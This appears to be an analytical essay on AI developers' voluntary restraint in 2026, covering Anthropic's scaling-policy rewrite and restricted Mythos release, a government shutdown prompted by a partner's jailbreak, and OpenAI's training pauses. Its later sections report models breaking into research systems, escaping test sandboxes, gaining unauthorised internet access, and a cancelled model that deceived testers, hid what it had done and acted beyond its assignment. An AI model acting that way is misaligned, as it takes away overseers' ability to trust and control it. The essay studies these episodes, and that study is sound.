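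The rewrite also replaced a threshold that Anthropic was approaching. The old policy required the company to explain how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals if that model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but said that it was becoming harder to rule this out confidently. It voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 set a much higher threshold.

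In return, Anthropic added two kinds of document. One is a Risk Report, published every three to six months, which covers its public models and its riskiest internal ones and explains why the company thinks their benefits justify their dangers. If a decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models are already dangerous, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. The company must also describe its competitors' safeguards and its own efforts to obtain regulation. This is more demanding than the 2024 clause, which required a public acknowledgement but no special vote.

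The other document is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on but doesn't treat as binding. One goal was to find more ways around its weapons filters than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

### Appendix A and a careless rival

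In Appendix A of the policy, Anthropic sets out what it will do in three situations. Two concern "highly capable" models, which could dramatically speed up AI research.

| Situation | Evidence required | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
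| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence shows a significant improvement that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

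In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay in the case that most worried it, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Its promise to match careful competitors can also easily fail to apply, because every competitor must qualify. If there were five competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of qualifying, all five would qualify only 33% of the time.

A competitive shock could therefore end a pause. Suppose Anthropic is holding back a highly capable model that nobody else can match, and a rival unveils an equally capable one with poor safeguards. Anthropic has lost its lead, so it no longer has to delay. Similarly, the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' race model takes only as much care as its margin allows.

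Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors could still help by assuring them that the company won't exploit their caution. Askell and colleagues thought this kind of assurance would build trust. But Anthropic would need evidence about other companies' unreleased models and private safeguards, which it admits it will often lack. Karnofsky wrote of these promises that "both the downsides and upsides of this content are pretty low".

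Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February without changing the three scenarios. In April it added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so, then gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. In May it revised a threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4, of 8 July, redefined the threshold for automated research. It also guaranteed only that at least 200 employees could read completely unredacted Risk Reports, where previously all staff with regular clearance could. Anthropic still listed 3.4 as the latest version on 2 December.

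Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company meets the research threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that plausibly results from automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if models would normally improve ninefold in a year, by the company's measure of computing and efficiency, they would have to improve 81-fold.

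*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models. The company did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met it. Appendix A covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so the promises for highly capable models may soon apply. But the company did not say which models it meant or when it expected them, and it was still "evaluating the implications".

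### Critics and defenders

Critics of version 3.0 had good reason to feel misled. The old policy always had an escape clause, but Anthropic let people believe its promise to pause was firm, and Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for this impression. Williams and Freund note that some people now trust its remaining promises less. They also fear that other companies will treat the rewrite as permission to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything like a Risk Report. According to the AI Safety Index, four leading companies had weakened or abandoned promises to pause by July 2026. Anthropic's example is hard to blame for all of this, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind had added competitor clauses a year earlier.

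A pledge to pause also served purposes that a report can't. It made releasing a dangerous model more damaging to the developer's reputation, and an actual pause would have warned governments in a way that a long document with an alarming conclusion probably won't. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Outsiders have had some influence, however. METR reviewed part of the August 2026 Risk Report with access to the unredacted text and concluded that the public version understated how much AI research was speeding up.

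Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues that the old pledge made it harder for the company to judge dangers honestly. If Anthropic decided that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to stop work, perhaps for years. Staff therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models were less capable or safeguards stronger. Karnofsky felt this pressure himself, though he does not think staff made unreasonable decisions.

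He also doubts that a pause by Anthropic alone would persuade anyone. Pausing while the evidence of danger remained ambiguous would make the company look alarmist and help competitors raise money and recruit staff. He says some of them would see a pause as an opportunity rather than a reason to slow down. He does not rule out a unilateral pause in future, but he opposes promising one before knowing the circumstances.

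Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came to view it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options: keep the pledge and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last because they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they thought candour was better than a promise it would not keep.

This argument is persuasive about a pause lasting years, but less so about the pledge's everyday effects. Karnofsky himself credits the old policy with making Anthropic build much stronger defences against misuse. He attributes this mainly to having a clear public goal that leaders supported, rather than to the threat of a pause. The red-teaming goal that Anthropic met early fits his explanation. But the company thought it could achieve that goal, so meeting it doesn't show what would happen if a safeguard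 proved expensive and a rival was about to launch.

Williams and Freund also complained that a company which blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic has since partly met this complaint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive proposed legislation that would include outside audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself, though he still called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. In October, Mowshowitz had interpreted the company's share-offering documents as saying that it would admit outside evaluators unilaterally but would not slow down alone. A month later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It was therefore still willing to delay releases after dropping the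 pledge.

### A sudden shock or steady pressure

The dates are weak evidence that DeepSeek's R1 started the retreat, because each has a more ordinary explanation. Google DeepMind added its competitor clause in February 2025, within weeks of R1's release, and OpenAI followed in April, but the Seoul signatories had to publish their frameworks by 10 February. Karnofsky also began pushing for a new policy at Anthropic that February, but he had joined the company full-time in January to work on its policy. Anthropic had broadened its own clause three months before R1 appeared.

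No single launch explains the February 2026 rewrite either. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex less than three weeks earlier, but by then Karnofsky had been working on the change for about a year. He denies that any recent event prompted the change and says he wishes it had happened much sooner. He is defending his own work, but Kaplan's remark to TIME also described general conditions, not a particular competitor. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that, without regulation, no company could slow down alone.

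By the standard used for earlier cases, Anthropic openly rewrote its pause commitment under steady competitive pressure. Its own progress probably affected the timing more than any rival's did. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky thought that abandoning the pledge at the last moment would set a worse example than revising it early. The promise had constrained Anthropic little while its models were far from the levels that might require a pause, and the company withdrew it as the models approached those levels.

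## Claude Mythos and the return of restricted release in 2026

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after dropping its pause commitment, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it didn't plan to offer the model to the public. Instead it chose a restricted release, giving the model only to selected organisations. Anthropic's reason was the model's skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that let attackers break into or crash a system. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

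People who defend software can use the same skill to find and repair flaws. Anthropic wanted to give them a head start before other developers built equally capable models.

### Access to Mythos

Eleven partners joined at the launch, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use Mythos to search their own systems and open-source code for flaws. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free usage. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. The company set no end date. It planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model and eventually offer models of Mythos's class widely.

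Anthropic continued to document its models. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the model's card ran to 244 pages and was the company's first for a model it wasn't selling commercially.

On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. By then the original partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to the company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). OpenAI had staged the release of GPT-2 by giving everyone successively larger versions, whereas Anthropic gave its strongest model to a growing list of organisations and then gave the public a filtered one.

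| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations |
| 14 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security workers |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations; President Trump signs an order on AI and cybersecurity |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to partners |
| 12 June | The US government restricts both models, and Anthropic switches them off |
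| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

### Nine weeks to a public version

Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers showing signs of dangerous hacking. The public therefore got a Mythos-class model after a nine-week wait but still can't use its full hacking ability.

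A rival launch does not explain the timing, because OpenAI did not announce a comparable model until 26 June. Fable's release is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement a week earlier, on 2 June, that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release. Testers had been attacking Fable's safeguards for weeks, so the company must have known on 2 June that a launch was close.

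A possible explanation is that Anthropic gave up on precision. It had said that the hard part was making safeguards both strong and precise, and Fable's were strong but imprecise. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company blocked many requests it knew were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Anthropic also doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before launch.

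Anthropic has kept the two-part release since then. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that on 1 September it made Fable 5.1 public and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners. Anthropic did much the same with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. In October it moved its original partners into a three-tier access programme that any security team can apply to join. The norm has narrowed from withholding a whole model to withholding some of its abilities. If the classifiers work, the change leaves the public only slightly less protected.

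There is little evidence that Anthropic lost customers by waiting to release Mythos. The company kept selling its other models, and investors valued it at $965 billion in May, while it was still withholding Mythos (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Neither fact shows how much Mythos would have earned in those nine weeks.

The safeguards on Fable had a clearer downside. To catch misuse, Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days, a change that it said "carries real costs for us with customers". It has since relaxed this rule. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says eligible customers can use the newest model without data retention while the company finishes a monitoring system that works on data in customers' own storage.

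### OpenAI's wider gate

OpenAI responded to Mythos within a week by offering thousands of verified defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model that it had trained to refuse fewer security requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* contrasted OpenAI's preference for broad access for people whose identity it had checked with Anthropic's preference for a short list. But OpenAI had launched its verification programme in February (Willison, 2026), so it had chosen this approach before Mythos appeared. Users could qualify for easier access by submitting a photo of a government identity document, a lighter check that was reasonable for a weaker model.

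Here a rival's advance seems to have encouraged caution, or at least not discouraged it. OpenAI responded with a gated model of its own, when it could have given everyone a less restricted one. In *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, beefed-up Trusted Access for Cyber program* (2026), an analyst at Constellation Research saw "a more secure release cadence" emerging.

The harder test came when OpenAI had a model closer to Mythos. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported on 26 June that Sol, the strongest of three new models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which measures how well models turn software flaws into working attacks, while producing about a third as much text. Anthropic's visible lead on ExploitBench had lasted 80 days. Sol found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but didn't complete a full attack on its own.

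OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, then opened it to everyone 13 days later with its own classifiers and account checks. The restriction was much shorter than Anthropic's, and OpenAI did not choose it freely.

Google was in a different position because it was a Mythos partner, and it later helped Anthropic draft common rules for judging attacks on safeguards. Musk announced just before GPT-5.6's launch that xAI's Grok 4.5 would soon be public, according to Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026). This would count against the norm only if Grok 4.5 had similar hacking skill.

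### The government restricts Fable and Mythos

Mythos alarmed the Trump administration, which had favoured leaving AI companies alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* says the model pushed the administration into "an unprecedented role as industry gatekeeper". Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reports that Trump's order of 2 June asked developers to submit their most powerful models for government review 30 days before release. Compliance was voluntary, and Anthropic released Fable seven days after the order, too soon for a full 30-day review, although government testers had already examined its safeguards.

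At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive under export-control law. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a Mythos partner. They had found a jailbreak, or way past the safeguards, and used it to get Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The company later tested eight other models, including some much weaker ones, and all of them could write the same exploit code.

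On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 back for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the remaining restrictions four days later, and Fable returned on 1 July after 19 days offline. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupted ordinary programming more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its strongest models, computing power for tests and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. DW reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitments, such as detecting and dealing with security risks, in the letter lifting the controls.

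The episode also led Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to begin drafting a standard for scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they unlock, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. Under the current proposal, a jailbreak scores low on ability unlocked if widely available tools can already do the same. The same jailbreak will therefore count as less severe as competitors release stronger models. Competitor clauses apply this reasoning to whole policies.

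### Whether a government request leaves a choice

Anthropic voluntarily withheld Mythos in April. It had discussed the model with officials, but no law or order required it to do so. Its shutdown of Fable in June, however, was compulsory.

GPT-5.6 is the difficult case because its restrictions may not have been entirely voluntary. OpenAI wrote that it limited the preview at the government's request and didn't believe such a process "should become the long-term default". It called the first users partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", whereas Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) said that the government had approved them. OpenAI also said it was releasing the model in phases because benchmarks can't capture every way people might misuse a model, so it might have held some kind of preview without the request.

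But OpenAI made its decision two weeks after the government forced its closest rival to switch off its best model. According to a Politico report that Bove cites, officials had also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and Amodei had resisted. A company that refused a similar request in late June could reasonably expect trouble. OpenAI was legally free to refuse but had little practical choice, so its 13-day restriction is poor evidence that it valued the norm.

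In the repeated game described earlier, a norm fails if nobody punishes the company that breaks it. The government supplied a large punishment. If Fable brought in a tenth of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate (an invented share), losing it for 19 days would have cost about $350 million, or 350 times the maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53. The loss would have been smaller if you count the customers who would have switched to other Claude models.

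A punishment supports a norm only if companies can predict what will trigger it. Anthropic had withheld its model, tested the safeguards for thousands of hours with outsiders and published the results. The government still shut the model down over a technique that, according to Anthropic, exposed nothing new. Paubox reported that Christopher Padilla, a former official in charge of export controls, warned of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". A developer might conclude that it should befriend officials rather than test more. It might also become warier of letting partners look for jailbreaks, since a partner's report caused the shutdown.

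Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Such a process would turn the voluntary norm into law. For now, officials make requests that companies can't safely refuse, and there is no published standard for companies to meet.

### Computing costs, publicity and favoured partners

Sceptics doubted that safety was Anthropic's real reason for withholding Mythos, and some suspected that the company lacked the computing power to serve it to everyone. The price offers some support for this, since Mythos Preview cost two and a half times as much per token as Fable later did. Even Fable was scarce when it returned in July. For the first week, many subscribers could spend only half their weekly allowance on it, and after that they had to buy credits to use it.

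However, those measures show how a company can manage a shortage without withholding a model. Anthropic could have charged a high price or capped usage in April. Instead, it offered $100 million of free usage, enough for 800 billion tokens of output at the list price. Limited computing capacity probably meant that Anthropic gave up less by restricting the model, but it doesn't explain why security organisations got the model first.

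Publicity is a more plausible additional motive. InfoQ (2026) describes a Reddit discussion in which people suspected marketing and recalled how OpenAI had withheld GPT-2. As with GPT-2, the warning advertised the model, and Anthropic was soon to file for a share offering. But the evidence of danger was much better than in 2019, when OpenAI could mostly only predict misuse. Software maintainers had confirmed and patched the flaws that Anthropic described in April. For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, which lets it prove later what it had found without revealing the details now. Simon Willison, a software developer and independent observer, supported the restriction in a post titled *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

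The objection about favoured partners is the most convincing. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and in April they received a tool that many smaller competitors couldn't buy. Tech Jack Solutions, a minor trade site, asked who governs a coalition whose members compete with each other. Anthropic governed it, although it suggested that an independent body might eventually take over. Partners' rivals also benefited, because a repair to Linux or a web browser protects everyone who installs it. Anthropic widened the group considerably in June and opened the expanded programme to applicants in October. Still, for months a private company decided which businesses could use the best security tool available, much as OpenAI alone had chosen who could study GPT-2.

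### Moonshot removes hacking data

These restrictions would matter much less if someone published an equally capable model for anyone to download. In July the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Fortune (2026) placed near Fable's level. British and American government testers found it much weaker at hacking than the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But its safeguards did nothing to stop it from helping with attacks.

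Moonshot took more care with the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched on 23 October. The company had noticed that the model got better at hacking as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it this. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in two stages of training and removed it from both, while keeping general programming tasks. It then compared the resulting model with a version trained on everything, using a test in which a model receives a program's source code, a short hint and the finished program, and has three attempts to take control of the program. The test uses real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel.

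| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, also open-weight | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the security material | 90.5% |

The removal was modest, taking away about a sixth of the gain the model would otherwise have made over K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points). Moonshot lost little commercially, since K3.1 Pro still scored 65.7% on a demanding programming test, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

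The cut moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open model to below it. That matches Moonshot's stated principle, quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026): "We aim not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier". The company also said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Like a competitor clause, the principle permits more hacking skill whenever a competitor releases something stronger.

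The comparison with closed models is also slightly misleading, because Moonshot gave up control over how people use its model when it published the weights on Hugging Face in early November. Anyone with enough computing power can now try to train the missing skill back in, and the model's strong general programming ability should make that easier.

Even so, Moonshot accepted a limit that no law had imposed. China had proposed export controls on AI hacking tools the week before the launch, but Moonshot must have removed the material earlier, before it finished training the model. It may have anticipated the rules or wanted to calm Washington after the White House accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips. Neither motive required it to publish the 90.5% score, which showed how little hacking ability it had removed.

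## The training pauses and the cancelled model of late 2026

OpenAI paused part of its training in July 2026 and again in September, then cancelled a model it had planned to launch in October. Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January. Both companies kept releasing other models in the meantime, as did their rivals.

| Restraint | When | The company's own releases around then | Rivals' releases around then |
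|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | From about 20 July | GPT-5.6 update (30 July), GPT-6 Astra (3 September) | Kimi K3 (July) |
| OpenAI pauses training for 11 days | 20 September to 1 October | GPT-6 Sol and Luna (late September) | Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September) |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | GPT-6.2 Astra (by 23 November) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (23 October), Claude Fable 5.2 (9 November) |
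| Anthropic delays its next model | November to January | Claude Fable 5.2 (9 November) | GPT-6.2 Astra, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max (mid-November) |

Developers train large models in stages. First, in pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge quantity of text. Later, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives feedback on the results. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, and Anthropic postponed pretraining. Either step can delay a company's next release.

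### OpenAI's summer pause

On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It cited its models' break-in to Hugging Face's systems in July and early evidence suggesting that Astra, its next model, might reach "Critical", the top cybersecurity rating in its safety framework. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, with no end date, until smaller runs gave it more evidence that its models behaved as intended. Forlini reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

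The two-week pause had probably ended before the announcement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) dates the company's first emergency shutdown to 20 July. OpenAI also published a product update for GPT-5.6 on 30 July, so it was still improving its existing product while holding back the next one.

This pause is weak evidence that a norm survived competition, because a company whose own models have compromised its research systems has to repair those systems whatever its rivals are doing. Competition could affect only how long the repair took and how thorough it was. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but also said the incident had made them more urgent.

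Astra was a better test because OpenAI had already promised what it would do. Forlini reports that the company's framework committed it to pause development of any model that reached the Critical level. On 7 August OpenAI disclosed that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached that level. According to a White House official cited in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had voluntarily told the government that it would delay the release. OpenAI then stopped the Astra work that didn't meet its stricter security rules and let the rest continue.

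OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after that disclosure. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI had not announced an earlier launch date, so outsiders can't calculate the delay. But even if the company had meant to launch Astra on 20 July, the day of the first shutdown, the delay was only 45 days. OpenAI narrowed its pause commitment rather than dropping it, since it restricted the model and added safeguards before release.

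OpenAI's leaders described the situation very differently within days. In *An Alien Mind*, dated 6 September, chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argued that no developer understood its models well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. Two days later, in *The Work Now Within Reach*, Friar (2026) promoted Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Pachocki's position is consistent with both statements, because he thinks the best reason to keep training stronger models quickly is to defend against other people's. But any developer could give that reason at any time, as he seems to recognise when he warns against using it to excuse recklessness.

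### Where the computing went

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but part of that loss looks small in its own data. In the week after 7 August, the computing it allotted to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the fall.

The three percentages also imply that Astra had accounted for roughly a quarter of the computing in these workloads, and that the total fell by only about 2%. If Astra had been using 100 units, it lost 59.2, and other models gained 85% of that, or about 50.3. For 50.3 to be a 17.2% increase, the other models must have been using about 293 units, which puts the original total at about 393.

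The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* concluded that the computing had moved rather than stopped. This is right about the August restrictions but not about the July pause, when OpenAI's reinforcement learning dropped sharply. Moving the computing still served a purpose, because the aim was to avoid running one dangerous model under weak security. But it means that restricting a single model may barely slow the company as a whole. OpenAI drew much the same lesson, and it deserves credit for publishing figures that weaken its own claim to have made a sacrifice.

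Outsiders have few other figures. Experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the break-in probably cost $4 million to $15 million, which does not include the cost of the pause. OpenAI estimated that monitoring would add about 20% to the computing used by the monitored work. The company chose which workloads to analyse and did the measuring itself.

Critics also questioned the timing. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* noted that OpenAI's models had escaped their test environments at least three times in the three weeks before the August slowdown. On this view, the company acted after its precautions had failed. Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's example. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic maintained that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for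 such a pause. The article also observed that neither company was stopping.

### Eleven days in September

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, this time halting training and testing of its most capable models, after an experimental model gained limited internet access that it wasn't supposed to have. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that work resumed on 1 October. The public learned of this only on 23 October, when OpenAI announced that it had tightened security and barred internet access during such training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

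The pause did not interrupt sales. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 29 September 2026) reports that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before, during the pause. OpenAI was selling models it had finished while holding back ones that customers would not have seen for some time.

OpenAI later said that it had paused "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*), but it gave no figure. One rough way to estimate the loss is to compare the 11-day pause with the gap between the leading American companies, which Amodei says is rarely more than a few months. If the gap is three months, the pause equals about an eighth of it. The true loss could be larger if the new security rules slow later training, or smaller if researchers used the time to prepare experiments.

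In *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили*, Russian experts interviewed by the business news site BFM.ru doubted that OpenAI would really concede time to competitors and suspected a publicity motive. The suspicion is reasonable, as it was with GPT-2 and Claude Mythos. But this announcement required OpenAI to admit a second security failure within about two months, which is unlikely to attract customers.

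A shortage of computing power may have made restraint easier. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. A company that can't serve all its potential customers has less to gain from rushing out another model. Chips left idle by a training pause may also be useful for serving customers, though OpenAI did not say whether it used them that way.

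### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company was holding its annual developer conference the next day and could have announced the model there. OpenAI had expected the model to be a large improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help.

In internal tests, however, the model deceived people more than OpenAI would accept. It sometimes concealed what it had or hadn't done, and it took actions beyond its assignment without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

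This is the clearest case since 2022 of a company letting pre-deployment testing override a launch date. When Google's reviewers found in 2023 that Bard was not ready, Google launched it anyway. OpenAI's testers reached an unfavourable conclusion about a more valuable product, and the company gave up the launch. OpenAI was also trying to catch up at the time. Altman had told TIME that the company "fell behind where we wanted to be", in an interview quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*. The race experiment described earlier suggests that companies in that position would take more risks.

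Two things made the decision easier than it looks. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, so it already had a new model on the market. The faults in GPT-6.1 would also have harmed customers directly, because a business cannot use an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then lies about it. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it "peculiar that we even debate this" and compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. His comment, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, suggests that ordinary concern for product quality might have led to the same choice. A model that obeyed its users perfectly but helped a few of them build weapons would be a stricter test of voluntary norms, since most customers would never notice the danger.

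OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny. Siddiqui describes resignations and public warnings from former researchers that month, and California's Attorney General served his subpoena over the Hugging Face incident the day after the cancellation. In the repeated game described earlier, such events raise L, the loss a company expects once caution has collapsed. They may have strengthened the norm just as competition was straining it. If so, restraint could weaken as people forget the incident.

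The cancellation may not have lasted long either. By 23 November, the computer scientists Khanna, Putterman and Song had posted a paper whose main ideas they credited to GPT-6.2 Astra. Even if OpenAI had been ready to launch GPT-6.1 at its conference, the successor was in use at most eight weeks later, or about three weeks later if OpenAI had been aiming for the end of October. If GPT-6.2 is largely a repaired GPT-6.1, the cancellation was in effect a delay. That would not reflect badly on OpenAI, since testing is meant to find faults early enough to correct them.

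Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but said such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard and described the result. Outsiders know the model failed, but they can't tell how close it came to passing or how many earlier models would have failed the same tests.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". The company wanted to better secure the model's parameters and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. He wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had caused the delay. If so, the delay is better evidence of voluntary caution than either of OpenAI's pauses.

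Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead and between 12% and 23% of the lead over China. By that measure, the pause is a much larger concession than OpenAI's 11 days.

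However, starting training late does not have to delay the release. Anthropic could shorten a later stage of training or, as managers have often done under pressure, the final testing. It could also use the chips for other work in the meantime, as OpenAI's researchers did in August. Anthropic's current models stay on sale during the delay, as Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, and the company had introduced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 only three weeks before. Outsiders depend on Amodei for both the original November date and the new one. In early December the new date was still about a month away, and nobody could yet know whether Anthropic would keep to it if a rival launched a much stronger model.

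Other parts of the announcement are harder to reverse. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from training and running its most advanced models to projects such as alignment. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, argued that this reassignment made the announcement more than a delay. According to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones.

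Amodei thinks competition can spread such practices as well as destroy them. When new recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he says he tells them to let the companies they turned down know. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. This is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce and many care about safety. However, Amodei does not name the practices or companies, and he benefits if readers conclude that Anthropic's success makes the whole industry safer.

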